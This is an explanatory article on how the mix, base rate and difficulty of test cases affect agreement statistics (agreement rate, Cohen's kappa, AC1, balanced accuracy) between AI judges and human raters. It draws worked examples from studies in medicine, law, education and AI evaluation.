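# How the choice of test cases shapes measured agreement between AI and human judges

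## What an agreement score measures

An AI judge is an AI model that gives a verdict on something a person could also judge, such as which of two answers is better, whether a message is harmful or whether an act is wrong. Most AI judges are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. Developers use them because human verdicts are slow and costly to collect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and reported that GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time.

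Such figures are now the standard evidence that an AI judge works. For medical uses, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists 13 studies that report how often an AI judge agreed with experts. The results range from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. The studies tested their judges on different cases, and the same judge can score high on one set of cases and low on another, so the judge that scored 0.96 is not necessarily better than the one that scored 0.66.

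### How people validate an AI judge

A company might want a model to mark its customer service chatbot's answers as acceptable or not acceptable. Before relying on those marks, the company wants to know how well they match a person's. It first selects a set of cases. A case is one item to judge, here a customer's question and the chatbot's answer. People mark every case, the model marks the same cases without seeing the human marks, and someone counts the cases where the two marks match.

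*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents remember what happened during long tasks, used a typical procedure. The researchers sampled 300 answers from one model, 50 from each of six subsets of the test. At least two people, given the question and a reference answer, labelled each answer yes (correct) or no. The AI judge, Qwen3-32B, matched the human labels on 92.67 percent of the answers.

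Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, call the cases with human labels a "golden set." Ideally, they write, it would hold equal numbers of each category (in the chatbot example, acceptable and unacceptable answers). Developers seldom manage this because nobody knows the labels until people supply them, and some of the most important failures, such as safety violations, are rare and therefore expensive to find.

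### The two-by-two table

With two possible verdicts, every case lands in one of four cells, and the counts in those cells are enough to compute all the usual statistics. Applied to the chatbot, the counts that Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, chose for their worked example look like this:

| | AI judge: acceptable | AI judge: not acceptable | Total |
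|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: acceptable** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Human: not acceptable** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

| Statistic | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | (40 + 30) / 100 | 0.70 |
| Base rate of acceptable answers | (40 + 10) / 100 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity | 40 / 50 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 30 / 50 | 0.60 |
| Balanced accuracy | (0.80 + 0.60) / 2 | 0.70 |
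| Kappa | (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) | 0.40 |

The agreement rate is the share of cases on which the AI judge and the person give the same verdict. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines it the same way. Many papers call it accuracy, treating the person's verdict as correct.

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of cases that the human judge places in a given category. It depends only on which cases are in the set and how the judge classifies them, not on the model.

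When "acceptable" is the positive label, sensitivity is the share of answers accepted by the person that the AI judge also accepts. Specificity is the share of answers rejected by the person that the judge also rejects. The judge in the table is lenient because it accepts 20 of the 50 answers that the person rejected and rejects only 10 of the 50 that the person accepted. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals the agreement rate in this table only because the person accepted exactly half the answers.

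Neither the agreement rate nor kappa shows whether a judge is lenient or strict. If the 10 and the 20 changed places, the judge would be strict instead of lenient, but both figures would stay the same. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore advise researchers to publish the whole table. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, includes this table. Its AI judge and human raters agreed on 88.3 percent of answers. On 10.8 percent, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, for instance because it was factually consistent but underspecified, and on only 0.9 percent it accepted one that they rejected. Those shares give a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test built from Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge erred mostly by giving credit where people gave none.

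Whether such errors matter depends on the job. Often the company wants to know what share of its chatbot's answers are acceptable, and Collot and colleagues show how an imperfect judge distorts that figure. If the true share is x, the share that the judge marks as acceptable is

sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x).

In the example, this is 60 percent, while the person found 50 percent. Measured differences between chatbots also shrink, to the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is called Youden's J. Here J is 0.40, so two chatbots whose true shares are 20 points apart would appear 8 points apart. Balanced accuracy is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which is why Collot and colleagues prefer it for choosing a judge that will compare models.

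### Kappa and agreement by chance

One judge can match another on many cases without examining them. In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a textbook on medical statistics, Bland describes an observer, A, who answers "no" for 80 of 100 subjects. Observers B and C each agree with A on 80 subjects, but C answers "no" every time and could do so without looking at anyone.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to separate such cases. As Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, explain, Cohen extended an earlier measure by Scott from 1955. The idea is to work out how often two judges would agree if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, and then to give credit only for agreement beyond that level:

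kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement rate, and pe is the agreement rate expected if the two sets of verdicts were independent. The denominator is the largest possible excess of po over pe.

In the chatbot table, the person accepts 50 percent of answers and the AI judge accepts 60 percent. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept an answer 0.50 × 0.60 = 30 percent of the time and both would reject it 0.50 × 0.40 = 20 percent of the time, so pe is 0.50. The observed rate of 0.70 exceeds pe by 0.20 out of a possible 0.50, so kappa is 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than independent verdicts would produce, and a negative value means less. For Bland's observers, kappa is 0.37 between A and B and exactly 0 between A and C.

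Calling pe "chance" agreement can mislead, because nobody has observed the AI judge or the person guessing. The value is hypothetical and depends on an assumption about what unrelated verdicts would look like. Cohen let each rater keep their own rate of positive verdicts. Scott assumed one common rate for both, which gives an expected agreement of 0.505 and a coefficient of 0.39 for the same table. These are close to Cohen's values because the two raters' rates, 50 and 60 percent, are close. Under either assumption, pe depends partly on the base rate, so kappa changes when the mix of acceptable and unacceptable answers changes, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

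Papers on AI judges often report several coefficients alongside kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 of these papers and point out that five popular coefficients are always equal for two-way verdicts: Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. All five equal 0.41 on the chatbot table. Reporting more than one of them therefore adds no evidence. Kappa is slightly lower than their shared value when the judge and the person give positive verdicts at different rates.

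For graded scores, such as marks from 1 to 5, the correlation coefficients differ from one another. Researchers often measure agreement on these scores with Cohen's weighted kappa (1968), which gives partial credit for near misses.

### The human reference

Every statistic so far requires a human verdict for comparison, called the human reference. It may come from one person or from several, combined by majority vote or averaging, and the choice affects the score. In *BLUEX v2*, two reviewers and an AI judge applied the same yes-or-no criteria to 200 items. The judge agreed with one reviewer on 89.5 percent of the items (kappa 0.69) and with the other on 87.0 percent (kappa 0.64), and neither number is the single correct score.

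Pooling labels from several people gives a steadier reference. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) combined the labels of five experts and found kappas of 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 between the judge and the pooled labels on three scores. Individual experts' agreement with the judge ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. Pooling cancels some individual mistakes, but it also removes minority opinions that may have been reasonable, which is a real loss on subjective questions. Rao and Callison-Burch concede that their advice assumes reliable human labels, and they call that assumption tenuous for the open-ended tasks on which people most often use AI judges.

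An agreement rate is hard to interpret on its own because people disagree with each other. Suppose two careful people give the same verdict on 80 percent of the chatbot's answers. A model that copied one of them perfectly would still match the other on only 80 percent, and it would be odd to count the other 20 percent as the model's failure. Researchers therefore also measure how often people agree with each other, preferably on the same cases, and use that rate as a benchmark. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023, and their result was persuasive largely because GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

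The comparison has since become routine. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, the judge agreed with human annotators 86.7 percent of the time (kappa 0.71), and pairs of annotators agreed 88.9 percent of the time (kappa 0.76). The paper concludes that the judge agreed with people about as consistently as people agreed with one another. *BLUEX v2* treats its human-human kappa of 0.82 as the practical ceiling for any judge.

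A model can agree with human judges more closely than they agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models score 1,994 answers that three trained annotators had also scored. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.801. By the study's test, 23 models fell within the normal human range, and four agreed with the annotators more closely than the annotators typically agreed with each other. Han and colleagues leave open whether those four were more reliable than people or were oversimplifying complex judgments. The human benchmark also depends on the test cases, since people agree more on easy ones.

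### The verbal labels

To judge whether a kappa of, say, 0.40 is good, most papers use a scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). The scale labels a negative kappa "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and 0.81 or more "almost perfect".

The chatbot's judge is "fair", one hundredth short of "moderate". *EUDAIMONIA*, *BLUEX v2* and *Judge's Verdict* all apply these labels to AI judges.

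Landis and Koch devised the scale to have consistent words for discussing one example. They were reanalysing data on two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who had each sorted patients' records into four classes from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They described the scale's divisions as "clearly arbitrary", but Banerjee and colleagues recount that later researchers adopted them as standards. Bland prefers a variant in which the top label is "very good", because "almost perfect" seems too good to be true, and adds that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used.

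A deeper problem is that the labels don't depend on which cases were judged. A kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" whether the cases were easy or hard, and whether nearly all the answers were acceptable or only half. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, argues that agreement between raters is "a property of the testing situation, and not of the instrument itself", and that researchers must establish it again in each study. On this view, a label a judge receives on one set of cases does not carry over to another. In a small example of this, the same two neurologists, using the same four classes, agreed on 43 percent of the Winnipeg patients and 48 percent of the New Orleans patients.

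### Agreement as a sum over kinds of case

A simple identity connects the score to the choice of cases. Sort the test cases into kinds, in any way that puts each case into exactly one kind: by topic, by length, by difficulty, by where the case came from. Then

agreement rate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₘaₘ

where m is the number of kinds, w₁ is the share of the test cases that belong to kind 1, a₁ is the agreement rate on the cases of that kind, and so on. The proof is a matter of counting. Each product is the number of matches within one kind divided by the total number of cases, and the matches in all the kinds add up to all the matches. The identity needs no assumption about the judge, the people or the cases.

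If the two kinds are the answers the person accepted and the answers the person rejected, the identity becomes

agreement rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity.

Other fields have long used this version. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* uses it with people with and without a disease as the kinds. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024) apply it in *Mind your prevalence!* to models that predict the biological activity of chemical compounds. Kappa is not a sum of this form, because pe is calculated from the whole table, but the mix of cases still affects kappa through po, which is the agreement rate.

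Whoever assembles the test set determines the share of each kind of question, deliberately or not. *AMA-Bench* drew 50 answers from each of six subsets, so each subset counts for one sixth of the agreement rate, however common its kind of question is in real use. The AI judge's verdicts affect only the agreement rates within each kind, and those rates depend just as much on the human verdicts.

Guesné and colleagues similarly treat prevalence as a property of the test set, and sensitivity and specificity as properties of the model. This holds as long as the cases within each category stay similar. But acceptable answers range from obviously fine to barely acceptable, and sensitivity is an average of the judge's accuracy on each kind, weighted by how common that kind is. A tester can therefore raise sensitivity by replacing borderline answers with obvious ones, without changing the prevalence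 or the model. A kind of case missing from the test set has no weight in the agreement rate, so the rate would be the same whether the judge got all such cases right or all of them wrong.

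## How base rates raise and lower kappa

Even when a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a change in the base rate can lower its kappa from "substantial" to "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale. The size of this effect follows from the definition of kappa.

### Kappa for a judge with fixed error rates

Let p be the base rate of positive cases, q the share of cases that the AI judge calls positive, and J Youden's J, sensitivity + specificity − 1. In these letters, the formula from Collot and colleagues for the share a judge marks as positive is

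q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

The person and the judge both say "positive" on a share p × sensitivity of the cases. If their verdicts were unrelated, that share would be pq. Subtracting pq and substituting for q leaves an excess of p(1 − p)J. The excess of shared negative verdicts is the same size, because with p and q fixed, every additional shared positive brings an additional shared negative with it. The observed agreement therefore exceeds the expected agreement by 2p(1 − p)J. Kappa divides this by 1 − pe, the rate at which unrelated verdicts would disagree:

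kappa = 2p(1 − p)J / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

Suppose a model screens messages for harm, with "harmful" as the positive label, and has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9. It agrees with the person on 90 percent of messages whatever the base rate. Its kappa does not stay the same:

| Base rate of harmful messages | Share the judge flags | Agreement rate | Expected agreement | Kappa | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
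| 50% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 10.8% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Kappa drops at low base rates because the judge flags many more messages than the person does. By the formula, kappa equals J, here 0.80, when the base rate is 50 percent, or at any base rate when the judge and the person flag the same number of messages. Among 1,000 messages with a base rate of 1 percent, the person flags 10 and the judge flags 108. Of the judge's flags, 99 are false alarms, because it wrongly flags 10 percent of the 990 harmless messages. The number of false alarms doesn't fall as harmful messages become rarer.

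So far the person's verdict has counted as correct. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) derives kappa for two raters who both make mistakes, independently of each other. If each is right 90 percent of the time, on positive and negative cases alike, they agree on 82 percent of cases at every base rate. Their kappa, however, is 0.64 when half the cases are positive, 0.39 when 10 percent are, and 0.07 when 1 percent are. Two careful people would therefore also get a low kappa on a rare category, and an AI judge's kappa of 0.39 with a person might be as high as two people would reach on the same cases.

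### Why kappa falls below phi

The last column of the table gives the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no verdicts. Kappa is p(1 − p)J divided by the arithmetic mean of p(1 − q) and (1 − p)q, and phi is p(1 − p)J divided by their geometric mean, the square root of their product. The arithmetic mean is larger than the geometric mean unless the two numbers are equal, which here requires p = q. Kappa is therefore lower than phi whenever the judge does better than chance and its positive rate differs from the person's.

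Rao and Callison-Burch give this proof in terms of the cell counts and recommend using the gap between phi and kappa to measure how far the judge's positive rate is from the human's. In the screening example, the gap is zero at a base rate of 50 percent. At 1 percent, kappa is about half of phi because the judge flags almost eleven times as many messages as the person. The gap does not show whether a judge flags too much or too little, so printing the two positive rates is simpler.

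### The two paradoxes

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti published *High agreement but low kappa*, which described two patterns that researchers now call the kappa paradoxes.

The better-known effect of a lopsided base rate is to lower kappa, even when raters agree on most cases. In an example from Gwet, two raters classify 125 people. Both say yes for 118 and they disagree on the other 7, so they agree on 94.4 percent of the people, yet their kappa is −0.02. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows the same effect by altering real data. Two examiners had agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, with 52 shared yeses and one shared no, and their kappa was 0.18. Changing the shared verdicts to 27 yeses and 26 noes, while keeping the 7 disagreements, raises kappa to 0.77.

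Two AI judges can also agree on almost every case and have a kappa of zero. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), three models checked whether a medical chatbot's answers told patients to seek lab tests or a specialist. The models were compared with each other, without human labels. Llama and OLMo gave the same verdict on 97.58 percent of the answers, with a kappa of 0.000. OLMo and Qwen agreed slightly less often, on 96.24 percent, but had a kappa of 0.375. Almost every verdict was "no", so the agreement in both pairs came mostly from answers that both models marked "no". OLMo and Qwen had the higher kappa because they also marked some of the same answers "yes", which Llama and OLMo did not.

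The other paradox, as *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* explains, is that when two pairs of raters have the same agreement rate, the pair with more similar totals can have the lower kappa. Suppose a person accepts 60 of a chatbot's 100 answers. Judge X accepts 45 of those 60 and 25 of the other 40. Judge Y accepts 25 of the 60 and 5 of the 40. Each judge agrees with the person on 60 of the 100 answers. X's total of 70 accepted answers is closer to the person's 60 than Y's total of 30, but X has a kappa of 0.13 and Y has 0.26.

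Y has the higher kappa because it separates good answers from bad ones better than X does. X accepts 75 percent of the good answers and 62.5 percent of the bad ones, so its verdict is weak evidence of whether an answer is good. Y is far too strict, but it accepts good answers more than three times as often as bad ones.

### Proposed replacements for kappa

Most proposed remedies change the expected agreement, pe. The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (Byrt et al., 1993) sets pe to 0.5 for two categories, which gives 2po − 1. This in effect assumes that unrelated raters would say yes half the time, whatever the cases. Holley and Guilford had published the same formula in 1964 as the G-index. It only rescales the agreement rate, so it adds no information.

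Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, that defines chance agreement differently. It assumes that a rater either knows the right category or, on some unknown share of the cases, guesses between the two categories with equal probability. Agreement counts as chance only if at least one rater guessed, in which case the raters match half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximates that share by 4π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' positive rates. Half of this gives pe = 2π(1 − π).

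The account has some appeal because Cohen's expected agreement describes raters who guess on every case, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* repeats the criticism that nobody rates like that. If two experts call most cases positive because most cases are positive, kappa still counts the agreement expected from those rates as chance. But the approximation for coin-tossing is hard to accept on a test set that a developer has deliberately balanced. With π at 0.5, it equals 1, which implies that at least one rater guessed on every case, even if both were certain throughout.

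Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, raise a more basic objection: AC1's estimate of chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is the rate at which two unrelated raters with the same positive rate π would *disagree*. This rate shrinks as the cases become more lopsided, so for a given agreement rate AC1 rises while kappa falls. In their example, two raters each call 90 percent of cases positive and disagree as often as those totals allow, on 20 percent of cases. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability coefficients*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, reports a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.858 for one pair of raters diagnosing avoidant personality disorder. Vach and Gerke add that researchers should not apply Landis and Koch's labels to AC1, since it is usually higher than kappa,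 often by a wide margin.

The next table compares the screening judge with a useless one that never flags anything.

| Judge | Base rate | Agreement rate | Kappa | Prevalence-adjusted kappa | AC1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening judge | 50% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Screening judge | 10% | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Screening judge | 1% | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
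| Never flags | 10% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Never flags | 1% | 0.99 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

At a base rate of 10 percent, the prevalence-adjusted kappa is the same for the working judge and the one that never flags, and AC1 is higher for the one that never flags. That seems to rule out both measures for anyone who wants to know whether a judge can find harmful messages. Kappa and balanced accuracy both show that the judge that never flags is useless, but only balanced accuracy stays constant for the working judge as the base rate changes.

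Another remedy is to report agreement separately for positive and negative ratings, as *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends. This specific agreement is twice the number of cases that both raters put in a category, divided by the sum of the two raters' uses of that category. In Gwet's example it is 97 percent for yes and 0 for no, which shows that the raters never agreed on a no. Specific agreement also depends on the base rate. For the screening judge, specific agreement on "harmful" falls from 0.90 to 0.64 to 0.15 down the first three rows.

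### The case for leaving kappa alone

Werner Vach, a biostatistician, rejected the complaint in a 2005 paper titled *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter*. Vach and Gerke restate his position, arguing that an agreement rate cannot be interpreted without the base rate, so a measure that did not account for the base rate would be a bad one. Two unrelated raters who each say yes half the time agree on 50 percent of cases. If each says yes 90 percent of the time, they agree on 82 percent. An agreement rate of 80 percent may be respectable on a balanced set, but it is the lowest possible rate for two raters who both say yes to 90 percent of the cases. On this view, kappa should fall as the cases become more lopsided.

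At a base rate of 1 percent, only 9 of the screening judge's 108 flags are correct, and a filter that never flagged anything would agree with the person more often. Someone who has to act on those flags needs to know that agreement is poor, and a kappa of 0.14 shows this much better than an agreement rate of 0.90. An older argument for kappa comes from epidemiology, where errors in classifying people weaken the measured link between a risk factor and a disease. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* concludes that under certain circumstances kappa can indicate how well a study preserves that link.

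Vach's defence of kappa fails when people treat kappa as a property of the judge. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 has a kappa of 0.60 on a balanced set. The better screening judge, with 0.9 for both, has a kappa of 0.59 on a set with 10 percent harmful messages. A developer choosing between the two by their published kappas would pick the worse one. Vach is right that kappa describes how far two sets of verdicts agree on particular cases, but, as his critics say, it cannot be carried over to cases with a different base rate or compared across papers whose base rates differ.

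Neither kappa nor AC1 can make up for a test set with almost no cases of one kind. In Gwet's example, the two raters said "no" seven times in total, each time about a different person. Those seven verdicts are the only evidence of whether the raters can recognise a negative case. Kappa puts their agreement at no better than chance and AC1 is 0.94, but the only real solution is to collect more negative cases.

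### A judge that accepts almost everything

A bad judge can also have a high agreement rate when most of the test cases have the same correct label. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the National University of Singapore, used 366 incorrect Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback to help the students fix their mistakes, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5 percent of the items invalid, because they made wrong suggestions or commented on code that did not exist.

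Most of the judges correctly identified over 96 percent of the valid feedback but under 25 percent of the invalid feedback, a pattern Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias. On a set with 90 percent valid items, a judge at exactly those limits would agree with the experts on 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about 89 percent. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.605, not much better than the 0.5 of a judge that accepts everything, and its kappa would be 0.25. A reader could not tell from the agreement rate alone that the judge accepts three quarters of the invalid feedback.

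Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It caught 53.5 percent of the invalid feedback, the most of any model, but recognised only 83.8 percent of the valid feedback, the least of any. At the study's mix of valid and invalid feedback, these figures imply an agreement rate of about 82 percent, compared with 91 percent for a judge at the limits above. Gemini has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.69 against 0.61, while its kappa is slightly lower, 0.22 against 0.24. Per 1,000 items, Gemini would reject 40 of the 75 invalid ones and 150 of the 925 valid ones. The other judge would reject 19 invalid ones and 37 valid ones. Which is better depends on whether a wrong hint harms a student more than a missing one, and none of the coefficients takes that into account.

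Adding more judges helped less than it might have, because the judges tended to miss the same items. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 models. A majority vote caught only 19.2 percent of all the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item when at least four judges objected caught 30.9 percent, while still accepting 95.5 percent of the valid items. Jain and colleagues studied one task and leave open how far the pattern extends to others.

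### Balanced accuracy as a way to choose a judge

Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, make the fullest case for replacing these measures with balanced accuracy. They want a score that doesn't change with the mix of cases, doesn't depend on which category is labeled "positive", and reflects performance on both categories. The agreement rate doesn't meet the first requirement. F1, a popular score that combines sensitivity with the share of positive verdicts that are right, meets none of the three because it ignores correctly identified negatives. They object that kappa measures consistency between two raters, and argue that there is no reason to correct for chance if the human labels are the truth.

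One of the paper's examples compares two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 violated a safety policy. The kappas and phis below are calculated from the counts in that example.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Agreement rate | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Phi | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

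A shrinks the differences between chatbots less than B does because its J is higher, 0.61 against 0.49, and Collot and colleagues regard it as the better judge for that reason. But A's figures are also noisier. When a judge marks a random sample of n responses from each chatbot, the share q that it flags has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n), which is larger for A because A flags more responses. How well a judge can tell two chatbots apart therefore depends on J divided by √(q(1 − q)). On a given test set this ratio is proportional to phi, and by that measure A and B are practically tied, at least for chatbots with violation rates close to that of the test set.

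Their other example goes further in the same direction. When 20 percent of cases are positive, one judge has a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975, and the other has 0.20 and 1.00. The first judge has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.61 to 0.60, but the second never raises a false alarm and has a signal-to-noise ratio about 16 percent higher.

Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges with random error rates and five chatbots whose true violation rates lay between 1 and 50 percent. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of chatbots in the right order. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75.2 percent of the time, compared with 70.7 percent for macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two categories), 67.5 percent for the agreement rate and 61.7 percent for F1. The loss from relying on the agreement rate was more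 than twice as large when violations made up 0.5 to 5 percent of the labelled cases as when they made up 30 to 70 percent.

This is good evidence against choosing a judge by its agreement rate on a lopsided set, but weaker evidence against choosing one by kappa or phi, which the simulation did not include. The simulated judges also had sensitivities and false-alarm rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of them did worse than guessing. Real candidates are likely to differ less from one another.

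Balanced accuracy also depends on the base rate when the human labels contain errors. Gwet's two raters are each right 90 percent of the time and err independently. If one is the person and the other is the AI judge, the judge's balanced accuracy against the person's labels is 0.82 when half the cases are truly positive, 0.70 when 10 percent are, and 0.53 when 1 percent are. At 1 percent, most of the person's "positive" labels are mistakes, and the judge's score falls when it labels those cases correctly. For rare categories, careful labelling matters more than the choice between kappa and balanced accuracy.

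Collot and colleagues acknowledge that they also assume the judge has the same error rates for every chatbot. This assumption fails if the judge is lenient towards its own model family. A later section covers the separate problems that arise when base rates change after testing.

### Pooling cases with different base rates

Many evaluations ask several questions about each answer, such as whether it is complete and whether it is clear, and report one kappa for all the verdicts together. This pooled kappa can be high even when agreement on each question is no better than chance. Suppose a person marks 90 percent of answers as clear and 10 percent as complete. An AI judge gives positive verdicts at the same two rates, but its verdicts are unrelated to the person's. The two agree 82 percent of the time on each question, which is the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0 for both. The pooled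 agreement rate is also 0.82, but each judge's pooled verdicts are half positive, so the expected agreement is only 0.50. The pooled kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.64, which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

The 0.64 arises entirely because both judges say yes more often about clarity than about completeness. A judge that called every answer clear and incomplete, without reading any of them, would have an even higher pooled kappa of 0.80. Pooling also inflates balanced accuracy, which for the judge with unrelated verdicts is 0.50 on each question but 0.82 when the two are combined.

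This can happen even when the question is the same for every item. Half of a test set for harmful messages might come from an extremist forum where 90 percent of messages are harmful, and half from a knitting forum where 10 percent are. A judge could then reach the same scores by recognising which forum each message came from. A tester who adds an obviously harmless source to a set of mostly harmful messages may raise kappa without learning anything new about the judge.

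The effect appeared in an evaluation of ChatInvent, a drug-discovery assistant used at AstraZeneca. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), five experts scored the assistant's answers to 30 questions on four qualities. Their agreement was measured with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It was 0.63 for completeness and between 0.12 and 0.27 for relevancy, structural clarity and scope adherence. The four kappas averaged about 0.3, but pooling all the scores gave 0.54. Granqvist and colleagues explain that differences between the qualities raise the pooled kappa, and they advise comparing the AI judge with people one quality at a time.

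The experts' majority vote contained no negative verdicts for relevancy or structural clarity, and Granqvist and colleagues attribute the judge's low kappas with the majority on those qualities largely to this imbalance. In the same evaluation, the pooled kappa was high because the qualities differed.

Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with an easy question, which has 80 percent yes answers and a kappa of 0.9, and a hard question, which has 5 percent yes answers and a kappa of 0.2. The two kappas average 0.55, but Rao and Callison-Burch put the pooled kappa near 0.85. They recommend reporting the pooled kappa, the average kappa across questions, and the agreement on each item's overall verdict. Printing each question's kappa next to its base rate would show the failure on the hard question directly.

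## How the difficulty of cases changes agreement

Suppose an AI judge agrees with people on 98 percent of easy cases and 60 percent of hard ones. Its overall agreement would be 94 percent on a test set where 90 percent of the cases are easy (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60), but 71 percent on a set where 30 percent are easy (0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.60).

Balanced accuracy stays constant when only the base rate changes, but it still varies with the difficulty of the cases. Suppose half the cases of each kind are positive, so the base rate stays at 50 percent, and the judge errs equally often in both directions. Balanced accuracy then equals the agreement rate and falls with it from 0.94 to 0.71, while kappa falls from 0.88 to 0.43.

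The mix of cases can also reverse the order of two judges. Call the judge above C, and compare it with a judge D that agrees with people on 95 percent of easy cases and 75 percent of hard ones:

| Share of easy cases | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.2% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 71.4% | 81.0% |

C leads only when more than five sixths of the cases are easy. A developer who tests on mostly easy cases would choose C, then lose almost 10 points of agreement if the cases in use were mostly hard.

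### Spectrum bias in medicine

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* that a test can get falsely high scores if the study includes too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. They argued that a broader range might have prevented the early optimism, and later disappointment, about the carcinoembryonic antigen and nitro-blue tetrazolium tests.

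*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how the effect arises. Many diseases are a matter of degree, and doctors diagnose them when some quantity, such as blood glucose, passes a cutoff. Every measurement contains some error, and a small error can put a patient near the cutoff on the wrong side of it, but rarely one far away. Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on how many patients are near the cutoff. For example, a pregnancy test would look better in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or accompanying someone who is, than in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy.

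Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a diagnostic test in two populations, each with 20 percent of people having the disease. When people's values formed a single bell curve, with many near the cutoff, the test had a sensitivity of 85 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. When the sick and the healthy formed two separate groups, sensitivity was 98 percent and specificity was 99 percent.

Researchers tend to get two separate groups from a case-control study, because they recruit people known to have the disease from one place and people without it from another. In a hypothetical example from the same article, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97 percent in a case-control study, but 72 and 92 percent in the general population. If 10 percent of a doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result would be right 78 percent of the time based on the case-control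 figures, but 50 percent based on the population figures.

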